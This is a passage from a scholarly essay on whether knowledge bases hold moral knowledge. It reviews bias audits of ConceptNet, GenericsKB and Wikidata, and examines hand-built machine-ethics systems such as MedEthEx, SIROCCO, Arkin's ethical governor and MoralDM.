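Adam is right that the tag matters, though, because the engine treats only untagged entries as facts about the world. Her description of the contents as middle-class, male, professional knowledge is less well supported, because she inferred it from who the builders were and from the examples they published. Many of Cyc's entries, such as the one about half a lump of peanut butter, would probably have been the same whoever wrote them.

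### Counting biased statements

In *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) did count, using ConceptNet and GenericsKB, two knowledge bases that anyone can download. GenericsKB is a collection of general statements in plain English that its builders took from websites.

The researchers started with 321 words for groups of people and related terms from StereoSet, a test for stereotypes, and added a few missing ones, such as "Armenian". The resulting 329 targets covered origin, gender, religion and profession. They collected every ConceptNet link that contained one of these words and turned it into a sentence, so that a link between "American" and "citizen of America" became "American is a citizen of America". From GenericsKB they took sentences whose main topic was one of the targets.

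Two programs then labelled each sentence positive, negative or neutral. The first measured *sentiment*, the emotional tone of the words, using fixed rules. The second was a language model trained to judge *regard*, which is whether a sentence shows a group in a good or bad light. ("The nurse wept over the dead child" has a sad tone but doesn't make nurses look bad.) The researchers hid the name of the group from both programs, in case the programs had prejudices of their own. For each target t, the score for prejudice was simply a percentage:

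`O⁻(t) = 100 × (negative statements about t) / (all statements about t)`

They scored favouritism the same way, using positive statements. Crowd workers also labelled a sample by hand.

| | ConceptNet | GenericsKB |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about the targets | over 100,000 | about 30,000 |
| Positive or negative by sentiment | 4.5% | 36.5% |
| Positive or negative by regard | 3.4% | 38.6% |
| Sentiment labels that matched the crowd workers' | 83.1% | 70.3% |
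| Regard labels that matched the crowd workers' | 75.4% | 60.9% |

The examples from ConceptNet include links from "lawyer" to "dishonest" and from "church" to "brain washing", and a statement that a grandmother can forward numerous annoying prayer emails. There are also large differences between groups that the averages don't show. For one target in GenericsKB, every statement was negative on the regard measure. In ConceptNet, "Muslim" had an unusually high share of negative statements and "teacher" an unusually high share of positive ones. Some targets had thousands of statements and others had none.

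These percentages include favourable statements as well as hostile ones, so "British people are brilliant" counts as biased. Mehrabi and colleagues held that an ideal set of statements would show neither prejudice nor favouritism towards any group.

The labels are also rough. When the regard program marked a ConceptNet statement as prejudiced, the crowd workers agreed only about a third of the time. They agreed with the sentiment program about half the time, but it missed almost three-quarters of the statements that they considered prejudiced. The workers agreed only moderately with one another, and their values presumably affected their labels, a problem that also arises in collections of moral opinion.

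The paper's lists contain some obvious mistakes. One negative statement about "female" concerns cervical cancer. Those about "british" include "accident and emergency" and "actual bodily harm", the British names for a hospital department and a criminal offence. ConceptNet probably linked these phrases to "british" to mark them as British usage, but the program counted them as negative remarks about the British.

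Even so, the pairing of "lawyer" with "dishonest" is not a classifier error. The audit shows convincingly that ConceptNet contained prejudices and that some groups were the target of many more than others, but it gives only a rough estimate of their number.

### From the store into models

A biased entry matters more if other programs learn from it. Mehrabi and colleagues tested COMeT, a language model that other researchers had trained on ConceptNet to produce new statements in the same format. They gave it the same target words and collected 112,000 statements. About a quarter of the statements about religious targets were negative on the regard measure. COMeT also generated claims that Muslims cause terrorism and that Mexicans cause poverty. Mehrabi and colleagues then prompted a story-writing model that had learned from both ConceptNet and ATOMIC. For some religious targets, up to 60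 percent of its sentences were negative.

Both models had learned from large amounts of ordinary text before they saw any knowledge base, so these results alone do not show where the prejudice came from. In a further experiment, the researchers removed every ConceptNet statement that either program had labelled positive or negative, and retrained COMeT on the rest. The share of generated statements with neutral sentiment rose only from 62.6 to 63.2 percent, and the share with neutral regard rose from 78.2 to 78.6 percent. Human raters found a larger increase in neutral statements, from 55.8 to 60.5 percent.

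If most of COMeT's prejudice had come from the deleted statements, the change would probably have been larger. Perhaps much of it came from the earlier text, or from biased statements that the programs had missed. Filtering also reduced the share of statements that raters considered valid common sense, from 55.8 percent for the original model to 49.9 percent for the filtered one. The drop was largest for statements about national and ethnic origin, while statements about professions became no worse.

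ConceptNet's own developers had tried a different correction four years earlier. In *ConceptNet Numberbatch*, Speer, Chin and colleagues describe a set of word vectors, which represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words with related meanings. Such vectors pick up human stereotypes; for example, the vector for a nationality may end up close to the vector for a crime. From version 17.04 on, the build process counteracts this, and the developers say the resulting vectors are less prejudiced than word2vec and GloVe, two widely used sets.

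That correction changed the vectors but not the assertions, which is why Mehrabi and colleagues could still find the dishonest lawyer in ConceptNet 5.7. It also requires someone to decide which associations to weaken, because the statistics of word use don't identify which ones are stereotypes. For example, "nurse" and "mother" may both lie close to "woman", but most people would call only the first a stereotype.

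### Audits of Wikidata

More recent audits cover Wikidata, the free database behind Wikipedia. It mostly holds facts about particular people, places and things, so it is not strictly a common-sense knowledge base, but its volunteers face similar choices about what to record. Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, examined its entries on about 6.5 million people, downloaded in August 2026.

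Among the people with a recorded gender, 28.7 percent were women. Western Europe and North America accounted for about 53 percent of citizenship statements but have 14 percent of the world's population. About 2.5 percent of the birthplaces that Kronk could classify were rural, compared with 27.4 percent worldwide. More than 7 percent of the people with a recorded language spoke or wrote Czech, compared with about 0.15 percent of the world's population who speak it. The paper is a single-author preprint, and a few of its figures differ slightly between sections, but these limitations are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

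The entries on sexual orientation show how selection can mislead even when every statement is true. Only 0.23 percent of people in the knowledge base had such an entry, and 75.5 percent of those entries gave an orientation other than heterosexual. Volunteers rarely record what they consider unremarkable. Surveys suggest that about 12 percent of people are not heterosexual, but treating the entries as a fair sample would put the figure at three out of four, and assuming that everyone without an entry is heterosexual would put it at about 0.15 percent.

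An uneven record can still be accurate. Almost none of the Catholic priests in Wikidata are women, which matches the Church itself. Women make up 11 percent of the physicists in Wikidata, which could reflect who became a physicist, who got a biography or whom the volunteers chose to add. Kronk leaves it to future work to separate volunteers' omissions from gaps in their sources and from the effects of policy.

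Link prediction programs, which predict missing facts in a database from existing ones, can turn such a pattern into a claim about an individual. *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata* (2025) tested link prediction on occupations in 21 regions of the world. The predictions associated some occupations with a gender or an age group when a fair system would have treated them as neutral. The extent of the bias differed between richer and poorer countries. A historical shortage of women in a profession can thus lower the estimated probability that a particular woman belongs to it.

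### One sentence, two uses

Adam's side argues that choosing what to record, and in which categories, is already an evaluation. Defenders of a knowledge base can answer that recording a prejudice does not endorse it. "Lawyers are dishonest" is a good test of both claims because people say it about a respectable profession, mostly as a joke.

Suppose first that a program has to explain why people laugh at the line that it was so cold, a lawyer had his hands in his own pockets. It needs to know what people say about lawyers, so a builder enters:

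`ist(PopularOpinion, ∀x (Lawyer(x) → Dishonest(x)))`, by default

An entry recording that people distrust lawyers only reports an attitude, so an honest lawyer could add it without insulting herself. Deleting it for fairness would leave the program unable to interpret jokes about dishonest lawyers or predict that a jury will distrust a lawyer who testifies.

Now suppose that a letting agency uses the same knowledge base to rank people who want to rent a flat. Its program contains this instruction:

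`if KB ⊢ Dishonest(x), subtract 10 points from x`

If the sentence is confined to the context for popular opinion, lawyers lose no points because the engine cannot derive that any actual applicant is dishonest. If it is in the real-world context, every lawyer loses ten points unless a more specific entry marks that lawyer as honest. ConceptNet stores the sentence without any context, so a program that treats the link as a fact about lawyers will wrongly penalize them too.

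The defenders' reply therefore works for the first use, provided that the entry specifies whose opinion it is. But a correct label doesn't make the ranking fair. The agency could change its instruction to subtract ten points from anyone the neighbours are likely to distrust. The engine would then reason correctly from an accurate report, but lawyers would be back at the bottom of the list because the agency wants to please the neighbours.

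The critics can still ask why the knowledge base has an entry on the honesty of lawyers and none on the honesty of letting agents. A program can rank people only by the categories it has, so this choice affects who gets a flat. The entry shows that somebody thought lawyers' honesty interesting or useful enough to mention, which need not be a judgment about who is good. A doctor who lists cholera cases also chooses a category because something matters to her, but this doesn't imply that she disapproves of the patients.

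Some categories do require editors to take sides, however. Kronk notes that Wikidata currently records trans men and trans women separately from "male" and "female". Whether editors merge these categories or keep them apart, they take a position on a question that people dispute partly on moral grounds. The critics' claim is almost literally true here, for much the same reason that it is true of "terrorist" and other thick concepts. But it is too strong as a claim about every category in a knowledge base, since many, such as "corkscrew", involve no such dispute.

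### Carrying a value and knowing a moral truth

A knowledge base can therefore express values even if nobody entered a normative claim, but this does not mean that it contains moral knowledge. On the usual understanding, people know something only if it is true and they have good grounds for believing it. A colonial administration's database that sorted people by race would express values in every category, but few people today would say that it contained moral knowledge.

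Two knowledge bases can also carry opposite values. If volunteers from a tenants' union rewrote the store with the eighty entries, it might favour tenants as heavily as it now favours landlords. An auditor could find that the two slants are equal in size, but would need moral arguments as well as measurements to decide which version, if either, reflects what landlords and tenants owe each other.

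The scoring that Mehrabi and colleagues used has the same limitation. If their targets had included slave traders, the sentence "slave traders are cruel" would have counted as prejudice, just like "lawyers are dishonest". A filter that keeps only neutral statements would delete both. The knowledge base would then contain fewer prejudices but no more moral knowledge, and possibly less.

An inference engine can also use a stated value in ways it can't use a slant in selection. If somebody enters "landlords ought to repair broken boilers", the engine can apply it to a boiler that broke this morning. If somebody chooses forty unflattering entries about tenants, the choice itself isn't an entry, so the engine can't use it as a premise, print it in an explanation or weigh it against an objection. The choice can only make some answers easier to reach than others. A tenant who asked the system to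 explain an answer that favored her landlord would get a list of true statements about rent.

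## Built systems: moral rules, duties and cases written by hand

An inference engine can apply a duty to a new case only if somebody has stated the duty. Researchers in machine ethics, who try to build systems that represent and apply moral considerations, have mostly taken this for granted. They wrote down duties, prohibitions or already decided cases themselves instead of searching a general knowledge base for morality, and gave the program its facts separately.

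### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

Much of this research starts from the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) calls a machine an *implicit ethical agent* if its designers built moral considerations into the way it works. For example, a cash machine pays out the right amount, and an aircraft warns its pilots when they are close to the ground. An *explicit ethical agent* has general principles and works out what they require in a particular situation, even when they conflict.

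Moor's weakest category is the ethical impact agent, any machine whose actions have moral consequences, such as the robot jockeys in Qatar that reduced the demand for slave boys to ride racing camels. His strongest is the full ethical agent, which has consciousness and free will, as adult humans do. He thought researchers should aim for explicit agents, because full ones may never exist. Czyszczoń (2025) asks whether the four categories still help regulators now that the European Union has its AI Act.

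A robot that rejects every action it infers would lead to a death is hard to classify. It applies one general rule to any situation, but the rule is an instruction in its program, so the robot cannot cite it as a reason. A machine that stores "killing is worse than lying" as an assertion, and is programmed to consult it, is more explicit. Moor accepts that the difference may be a matter of degree. He would judge such machines mainly by the justifications they give, since people disagree about the right verdicts.

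Moor thinks a machine can make good moral decisions without consciousness, just as a chess program can play well without it. He takes more seriously the objection that computers lack common-sense knowledge, on which ethics often depends. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, he answers that a robot distributing aid after a hurricane might do well enough without much of it. On this view, a knowledge base such as Cyc could supply facts to a moral reasoning system, but the principles would come from elsewhere.

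Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, count some moral judgments as common sense, such as that murder is bad except in exceptional circumstances. They mention a puzzle called Cake or Death, in which a machine is unsure whether the ethical thing is to kill people or to bake them a cake. No moral philosopher would spend time on this question, but a machine has no answer until somebody enters one. Charisi and colleagues think it is hard to say which such judgments a machine needs.

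### Duties: a patient refuses treatment

The easiest moral theory to program has only one principle. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a program called Jeremy that recommends the action that will probably produce the most pleasure. For each person affected, the user estimates how pleasant an action would be, from −2 to 2, and how likely this is (0.2, 0.5 or 0.8). The program multiplies the two numbers and adds up the results for everyone affected.

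Suppose that killing one person would save five. If the user enters 2 for surviving, −2 for dying and "very likely" for each outcome, killing scores 5 × 1.6 − 1.6 = 6.4 and not killing scores −6.4. The program would therefore recommend killing the one person. Most ethicists reject that conclusion, so the team turned to theories with several duties.

The British philosopher W. D. Ross had proposed such a theory in 1930. He listed seven *prima facie* duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, each of which holds unless a stronger duty overrides it. He gave no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger, other than using one's intuition. The team wanted to learn a procedure from cases on which ethicists agree.

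Their medical adviser, MedEthEx, uses three duties from a standard list in medical ethics: to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy, or control over their own treatment. It deals with a single dilemma. When a competent adult refuses a treatment that a health worker has recommended, should the health worker accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind?

Each action gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. In one case, a patient has an infection that will probably kill him, and he refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure it because of long-standing religious beliefs. Trying again to change his mind scores +2 for avoiding harm, +2 for doing good and −1 for autonomy, because it challenges his decision. Accepting his refusal scores −2, −2 and +2 on the same duties. The ethicists favored accepting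 it, since he made the decision freely and it concerns his own body.

The team trained the program on this case and three others. The scores are in the order harm, good, autonomy:

| Patient's refusal | Try again | Accept | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, on religious grounds | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| Medicine that eases a virus's symptoms, because of false rumours | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
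| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, because he denies having cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
| Safe surgery on a facial growth, probably because of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

No set of fixed positive weights on the duties gives all of these verdicts if the action with the higher weighted total is chosen. Let a be the weight on autonomy, and h and g the weights on the other two duties. In the antibiotic case, accepting is ahead by 3 on autonomy and behind by 4 on each of the other duties, so the verdict requires 3a > 4h + 4g. The chemotherapy verdict requires 2h + 2g > 2a, or 4h + 4g > 4a. Together they imply 3a > 4a, which is impossible if a is positive.

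The team therefore used inductive logic programming, a method that learns logical rules from examples. It starts with a rule that is far too general, namely that every action is better than every other, and narrows it until it fits all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. The team made the wrong answers by swapping the two actions in each case. Write H, G and A for the first action's scores minus the second's. The learned rule prefers the first action if at least one of these lines is true:

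`H ≥ −4 and G ≥ −4 and A ≥ 3`
`H ≥ −1 and G ≥ −3 and A ≥ −1`
`H ≥ 1 and G ≥ −4 and A ≥ −2`
`H ≥ −4 and G ≥ 3 and A ≥ −2`

No difference can be lower than −4, so the condition "≥ −4" is always met. For the antibiotic, subtracting the values for trying again from those for accepting the refusal gives −4, −4 and 3, which satisfies the first line. The reverse subtraction gives 4, 4 and −3. This fails every line because the difference in autonomy is −3, and no line allows one below −2. The program therefore recommends accepting the refusal.

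In English, the rule is that the health worker should try again only if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either lead to some preventable harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. The program derived this normative claim from other normative claims, the four verdicts, so the result is consistent with the thesis that facts alone do not entail duties.

The program also needs facts: what the infection will do, whether the drug works and why the patient is refusing. The user supplies these by answering questions, and MedEthEx converts the answers into scores. The duties came from Beauchamp and Childress's standard list. The verdicts came from a 1989 book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist, whose views reflect a general consensus, according to Anderson and colleagues.

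To count as "fully autonomous" by the team's criteria, a patient must understand the situation and be free of outside pressure, pain, and irrational fears or values that are likely to change. Whether a fear is irrational is partly an evaluation, so "fully autonomous" looks like a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. A health worker who regards religious objections to medicine as irrational would enter +1 instead of +2 for accepting the refusal of the antibiotic. The program's advice would then be to try again to change the patient's mind, even though its rule hadn't changed.

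### How much MedEthEx learned

The dilemma has 18 possible cases, each combining one of three levels of harm, one of three levels of benefit and one of two levels of autonomy. After training on four cases, the program gave the answer the ethicists considered correct in the other 14.

This is less impressive than it sounds. Nine of the 18 cases involve a fully autonomous refusal. The ethicists had already said to accept such a refusal when it will probably kill the patient, and the other eight follow if we assume that lower stakes never strengthen the case for objecting. The same kind of reasoning settles four more. The program had to go further in only two cases. In both, it is doubtful that the refusal is fully autonomous, and the treatment would not improve the patient's life beyond preventing harm. Refusing risks some harm in one case and severe harm in the other.

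The evaluation also relied on the same authorities as the training. It showed that the program could extend their judgments consistently, which is useful, but it gave no evidence about whether Buchanan and Brock were right about religious refusals.

Anderson and Anderson later built GenEth, which develops rules for other fields in dialogue with ethicists. They evaluated it with an "Ethical Turing Test," which compared the system's choices with those of ethicists. The ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88 percent.

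### Cases: an engineer with a secret

The computer scientist Bruce McLaren doubted that a program should decide moral questions, because he thought problems in ethics are too poorly defined. His system SIROCCO instead finds material that a person could use to reach a decision. It draws on the published opinions of an ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States.

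Suppose a landlord's lawyer hires an engineer to inspect a block of flats. The engineer finds that the building may collapse, and the lawyer tells her to keep this confidential. Under the society's code, engineers must put public safety first and also protect their clients' confidences. Neither principle specifies how much danger justifies breaking a confidence.

The board's opinions give more detail, because in each one the board explains which facts made which principles relevant. McLaren treated these links as *extensional* definitions, which list examples of the thing defined. For example, one might define "public safety" by listing the collapsing balconies, contaminated wells and faulty brakes to which the board had applied the principle.

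Someone first rewrites the engineer's story for SIROCCO in a restricted language, as a sequence of events with named participants. The program looks for stored cases with similar events and compares them with the new one in more detail. It then lists the cases and principles that seem relevant. The engineer might receive a case in which another engineer kept quiet about a dangerous structure, along with both parts of the code. She would have to decide for herself whether to warn the tenants.

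The factual part of SIROCCO's cases describes the events, including who hired whom, what the engineer found and whom she told. The engineering society supplied the code and its board supplied the rulings, both based on the society's professional authority over its members. SIROCCO's output is therefore a report of the society's norms.

McLaren evaluated the system by comparing its suggestions with the principles and cases that the board had cited. He found that the links between principles and facts helped it predict what would be relevant to new problems. It retrieved useful cases but did not do as well as the board. However, this comparison measures research skill, so a high score would not show that the system gives good advice.

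Someone also has to transcribe every case by hand, and their choice of words can introduce the slant that auditors look for in a large knowledge base. If the transcriber writes that the engineer "found a defect", the program may retrieve cases about poor workmanship. If he writes that she "found a danger to the tenants", it will more likely retrieve cases about public safety.

### Rules: deontic logic and a conflict of duties

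One could instead write the engineer's duties as rules in deontic logic, using the operator O:

1. `O(¬Tell)`
   She ought not to tell anyone outside the case about the defects.
2. `O(Warn)`
   She ought to warn the tenants.
3. `Warn → Tell`
   Warning the tenants means telling them about the defects.

The logic includes a rule that if one thing necessarily involves another, a duty to do the first is also a duty to do the second. Lines 2 and 3 therefore imply `O(Tell)`, which makes telling obligatory. Whatever is obligatory is also permitted, but line 1 forbids telling. An engine that used classical logic could derive anything from this contradiction, including a duty to set fire to the building.

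Most people would say that the engineer has a hard choice, not that she has contradicted herself. A builder who wants to represent hard choices has to change the logic or the rules, for example by adding an exception to the rule about confidences for when a life is in danger, or by ranking the two duties.

Charisi and colleagues describe a system of the second kind, which Dennis and others designed for autonomous machines. The software has a ranked list of principles, such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property". A separate component labels each available action with the principles it would violate. The software then picks the least unethical action according to the ranking. If safety ranks above confidentiality, it would warn the tenants rather than keep quiet.

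Here the labels are the factual part and the ranking is the moral part. In the engineer's case, the system's developer could take the ranking from the engineering profession's code. But the ranking, like "killing is worse than lying", contains no amounts, so the labelling component needs a threshold to distinguish a loose tile from a collapsing building. Whoever sets that threshold makes a moral decision about how much risk to the tenants is acceptable, even though the threshold belongs to the factual part.

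Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues proposed using deontic logic to prove facts about a robot's behavior before anyone switches it on, such as that it will take only permitted actions and will perform every obligatory one, except where actions conflict. They did not commit to any moral code, and, as with s(CASP), the method would work equally well for a cruel one.

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, separate facts from morality more strictly. They write a machine's plan in the form "if the facts are such-and-such, do A". They derive a *test proposition* from a moral principle, which is a factual claim that must be true for the plan to be ethical. They allow observation or machine learning only for checking whether the test proposition is true.

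A delivery robot might have the plan "if you are late, use the emergency lane". To check this plan against the principle that one should act only on reasons that everyone could act on, a suitable test proposition would be that the lane would still save time if every late vehicle used it. Traffic data could show that this proposition is false, in which case the plan would fail, but it could not show that the principle is correct. Kim and colleagues draw their principles from duty-based ethics and leave the full defence of them to other philosophical works.

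### The laws of war in a weapon

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin made the most controversial proposal to write norms into a machine. From 2007 he described an *ethical governor*, a component that checks any use of lethal force proposed by the rest of a military robot. Charisi and colleagues cite it as an example of the most common approach in symbolic machine ethics, restricting a system's choices with rules.

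Arkin wrote the laws of war and a mission's rules of engagement as prohibitions and obligations. The governor's main test is roughly this:

`Permit(a)` if and only if `a` violates no prohibition and at least one obligation requires `a`

The governor lets the robot fire only if the robot has an obligation to do so, such as an order to attack a certain kind of target, and no prohibition applies.

In one of Arkin's scenarios, an unmanned aircraft finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. They are a legitimate target and there is an obligation to engage them, but the rules of engagement protect cemeteries, so the governor withholds fire. To reach this result, it needs data that identify the people as fighters and the place as a cemetery, and that show where the cemetery's boundary runs.

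The prohibitions come from treaties that states signed, and commanders add further rules for each mission. These sources have more authority, at least legally, than the ethicists behind MedEthEx. But the governor's conclusions are still detached statements in Raz's sense, so a pacifist could accept them while thinking that every shot the governor permitted was wrong.

Who counts as a combatant is partly a legal question, since civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. A camera may show a farmer loading boxes of ammunition onto a truck, but lawyers disagree about how far from the front such work still counts as taking part. The rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks that would cause excessive harm to civilians in relation to the military advantage, is even harder to program. The treaties give no figures, so a programmer who turns the rule into a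 number has to decide how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge would justify.

Arkin's team tested a prototype in simulation, where the computer already had the facts about each target. This could show whether the governor applied its constraints correctly, but not whether a robot on a battlefield would recognise a wounded soldier who was trying to surrender. The British roboticist Noel Sharkey objected that machines could not reliably distinguish civilians from combatants. Arkin hoped that robots would eventually comply with the law better than soldiers do, partly because they don't feel fear or anger. Both may be right, because Sharkey was describing the machines of the time and Arkin was describing future ones.

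### Whether a few cases are enough

Critics of these systems say that rules learned from or tested on a few tidy cases will fail on others. For example, suppose the patient who refuses the antibiotic in the MedEthEx case has an infectious disease and lives in a crowded hostel. MedEthEx measures only harm to the patient, not to the other residents, so the scores for accepting his refusal are still −2, −2 and +2, and the program still recommends accepting it.

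Anderson and colleagues expected such failures. Their method goes back and forth between cases and principles, as the philosopher John Rawls recommended, so they treated a counterexample as a reason to retrain the program or add a duty. They also thought that medicine, law and journalism might each need their own duties. This is reasonable, but the program cannot recognize counterexamples itself, so someone with moral knowledge has to watch for them.

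The team also used the MedEthEx rule in EthEl, a system for the care of elderly people. EthEl applies the rule to decide when to remind a patient to take a medicine and when to tell a doctor that the patient has refused. The doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could cause and how many hours would pass before that harm occurs, and the scores rise as time passes. The team decided that the rule carried over to this setting, which the program could not check, and treated notifying the doctor as equivalent to talking to the patient again. But a patient may mind a report to her doctor much more than a second conversation, and the autonomy scores do not distinguish between the two.

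Charisi and colleagues partly defend narrowness. They think symbolic methods work best in limited fields where designers can predict the situations, and in such fields engineers can verify a system before anyone uses it. But it is hard to turn abstract guidelines into something a machine with sensors can apply, because a programmer usually has to choose one interpretation of each term.

Kim and colleagues raise a different problem, which more cases would not solve. They cite experiments in which professional ethicists' intuitions about cases were as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as other people's. If those findings hold, a program trained on ethicists' verdicts may learn their mistakes. One answer is that MedEthEx's rule is four lines long, so anyone can read it and object. Deriving duties from first principles still depends on human judgment, since philosophers disagree about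 the principles too.

### Language models that fill in the scores

Writing cases by hand is slow, and language models can now do some of the work. In the 2025 paper *Moral Compass*, Aijaz, Batra and colleagues call earlier systems narrow, including the Andersons' work and MoralDM, a program that drew on Cyc's contents. They collected 13,576 posts from 28 Reddit forums in which people described a situation and asked whether they were in the wrong or what they should do.

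A language model read each post and filled in a form with the action, the people involved, the consequences, whether the person's intention was good or bad, which ethical principles the act upheld or violated, and whether it was morally right, wrong or grey. It also scored some of these numerically. In a comparison of five models on a sample, the most accurate model's scores differed from human scores by an average of 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. Eight ethicists rated the output for 32 cases and mostly agreed with it, though Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge that this sample is too small to support conclusions about the whole collection.

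A weighted sum then combines the scores for consequences, intention and principles. Suppose someone lies to spare a friend's feelings, and the lie scores 0.4 for consequences, 0.8 for intention and −0.6 for principles. With equal weights the total is 0.2, so the lie is rated slightly good. If principles get a weight of 0.6 and the others get 0.2 each, the total is −0.12 and the rating becomes slightly bad. Aijaz and colleagues let users choose weights to match the moral theory they favour in a given field, so part of the moral judgement still comes from the user.

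The language model supplies most of the rest. In MedEthEx, a health worker estimated the harm and ethicists gave the verdict, whereas here the model does both from an anonymous account that may be invented. The model does not produce general rules like those in deontic logic, but it does determine which principles an act violates, a task that Dennis's system left to a separate component.

Aijaz and colleagues also turned the collection into a knowledge graph, a network of linked entries much like ConceptNet. Unlike the published samples from Cyc, the graph has a field for moral verdicts, so a user can search for every act marked "morally wrong". None of the fields they list records whose verdict it is.

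## Experiments on Cyc's contents: MoralDM and its successors

A research group at Northwestern University built MoralDM to make moral decisions the way people do. It handles only short dilemmas with two options, so it is about as narrow as MedEthEx. MedEthEx needs a health worker to enter how much harm an infection will do, whereas the group gave MoralDM 1.2 million facts from ResearchCyc. Any moral knowledge among those facts would have saved the group work, so whatever they had to add suggests what Cyc lacked, or at least what they couldn't find in it.

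### One dilemma, step by step

Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008), in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*, follow one dilemma through the whole system. It comes from a 1999 study by the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron. During a famine, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp. You could send it to a second camp instead, which would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Participants still tended not to divert the convoy.

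Psychologists explain such answers with *protected values*, also called sacred values, which people refuse to trade off against other goods. When a protected value such as human life is at stake, people care more about their own actions than about the overall outcome, so they would rather do nothing than take an action that kills.

**Translation.** A researcher first rewrites the story in simplified English. A language program turns the sentences into formulas, and the researcher chooses among the possible readings where a sentence is ambiguous. The group avoided writing the formulas entirely by hand because people who do so can shape them, perhaps without noticing, so that the example comes out right. With shortened names, part of the result looks like this:

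`(choices Selection1 Order1)`
`(choices Selection1 Inaction1)`
`(causes-PropSit (chosenItem Selection1 Order1) Save1)`
`(causes-PropSit (chosenItem Selection1 Inaction1) Die1)`

The choice is between giving an order and doing nothing. Giving the order saves the 1,000, and doing nothing causes their deaths. Another formula states that the order will cause the deaths of the 100.

The program then adds up the consequences of each option, counting a life saved as positive and a death as negative. Diverting the convoy scores 1,000 − 100 = 900, and doing nothing scores −900.

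**Detecting a protected value.** The knowledge base lists protected values for the culture the researchers want to model. A fixed set of rules checks whether either option would violate one of them. In this example, causing someone to die violates a protected value.

**Making numbers count for less.** The program compares the two scores roughly, with a tolerance k between 0 and 1:

`A` and `B` are close if `|A − B| ≤ k × (the larger of |A| and |B|)`

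The numbers 100 and 1,000 differ by 900, which is 90 percent of the larger number, so they count as close if k is at least 0.9. The higher k is, the less the numbers matter. MoralDM raises k when a decision involves a protected value and otherwise lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

For the convoy, Dehghani and colleagues report that k starts at 0, that the protected value raises it to 1, and that the two scores therefore count as close. Their printed formulas don't produce this result. The formula for the increase gives 0 instead of 1, and the scores, 900 and −900, differ by 1,800, which is too much to count as close even if k is 1. The program presumably did something slightly different.

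As the procedure is described, the size of the second camp would make no difference either. Even if it held a million people, the two scores would be mirror images, k would go from 0 to 1, and the program would still not redirect the convoy. With that many people at stake, some of Ritov and Baron's participants would presumably have changed their minds.

**Deciding by rule.** Three rules cover the possible cases:

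- If there is no protected value, choose the option with the higher score.
- If there is one and the scores are close, choose the option that does not violate it.
- If there is one and the scores are far apart, choose the option with the higher score.

The second rule applies to the convoy, so MoralDM does nothing, as most people would.

MoralDM also decides by analogy, using a separate part of the program that looks for solved cases with the same structure. In another of Ritov and Baron's dilemmas, a road safety program saves 50 lives a year in one area. Moving the money elsewhere could save 200 lives, but the 50 would be lost. Most participants declined to move it. MoralDM matches the money to the convoy and the two areas to the two camps, then applies the decision to do nothing to the new case. It accepts an analogy only if the scores count as close in both cases or in neither. If several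 solved cases are similar enough, MoralDM takes a vote among their decisions. If the rules and the analogies disagree, it follows the rules.

The program also adjusts k according to how the harm comes about, but the group's accounts differ on one of these adjustments. In the first paper, indirect causation makes the program more sensitive to numbers, whereas *MoralDM* and *Order of Magnitude Reasoning in Modeling Moral Decision-Making*, both by Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, describe it as making the program less sensitive. The difference doesn't affect the convoy case, where both options cause harm indirectly.

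### What Cyc supplied and what the researchers added

Cyc supplied concepts for everyday objects, people and events, such as refugee camps and orders. It also supplied patterns that helped the language program interpret words, for example by linking an order to the person who gives it and the person who receives it. Without these, the group would have had to define concepts such as convoys and trolleys themselves.

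The researchers added the rules for detecting protected values, the settings for k, the three decision rules, the preference for doing nothing and the solved cases. They do not say where the list of protected values or the information that death is bad came from. The program finds both in its knowledge base, but by then it also held the group's own rules. The researchers planned to extend "the valuation rules" to other cultures, which suggests they had written the existing ones.

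MoralDM's failure on one of Ritov and Baron's dilemmas, about Israeli settlements, gives better evidence. Its rules could not solve the dilemma because the program had no way to infer that Israelis treat the land as a protected value. Cyc's format could easily express this, since it only describes what some people value. But either the 1.2 million facts did not include it, or the program had no rule that could find it.

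This counts only weakly against Lenat's claim about killing and lying. The group used a subset of ResearchCyc, and none of the dilemmas they describe involves a choice between killing and lying, so they had no reason to look for his assertion. Their work does show that someone with access to a large part of Cyc could still write a program's moral rules by hand.

### How well it matched people

Dehghani and colleagues first tested MoralDM on eight dilemmas, taken from Ritov and Baron's study and a 2007 study by Michael Waldmann and Jörn Dieterich. The program made the same choice as the participants in all eight. Analogy failed in three, including the first, when the program had no solved cases yet, but the rules gave the participants' answer each time.

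MoralDM matched people in 11 of Ritov and Baron's 12 dilemmas. Rules alone matched them in 8, and analogy alone in 11. The language program could not translate 8 of the 12 dilemmas, so the researchers encoded those by hand, which brought back the risk of shaping the formulas to fit the desired answers. A separate test in *MoralDM* added four dilemmas from Waldmann and Dieterich to these 12, and the program matched the majority in 15 of the 16.

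These figures look less impressive next to a program that always answers "do nothing". Two members of the group later wrote that this was the right answer to all their dilemmas except eight by Waldmann and Dieterich. If that includes all 12 of Ritov and Baron's, such a program would have matched people's answers on all 12, one more than MoralDM did.

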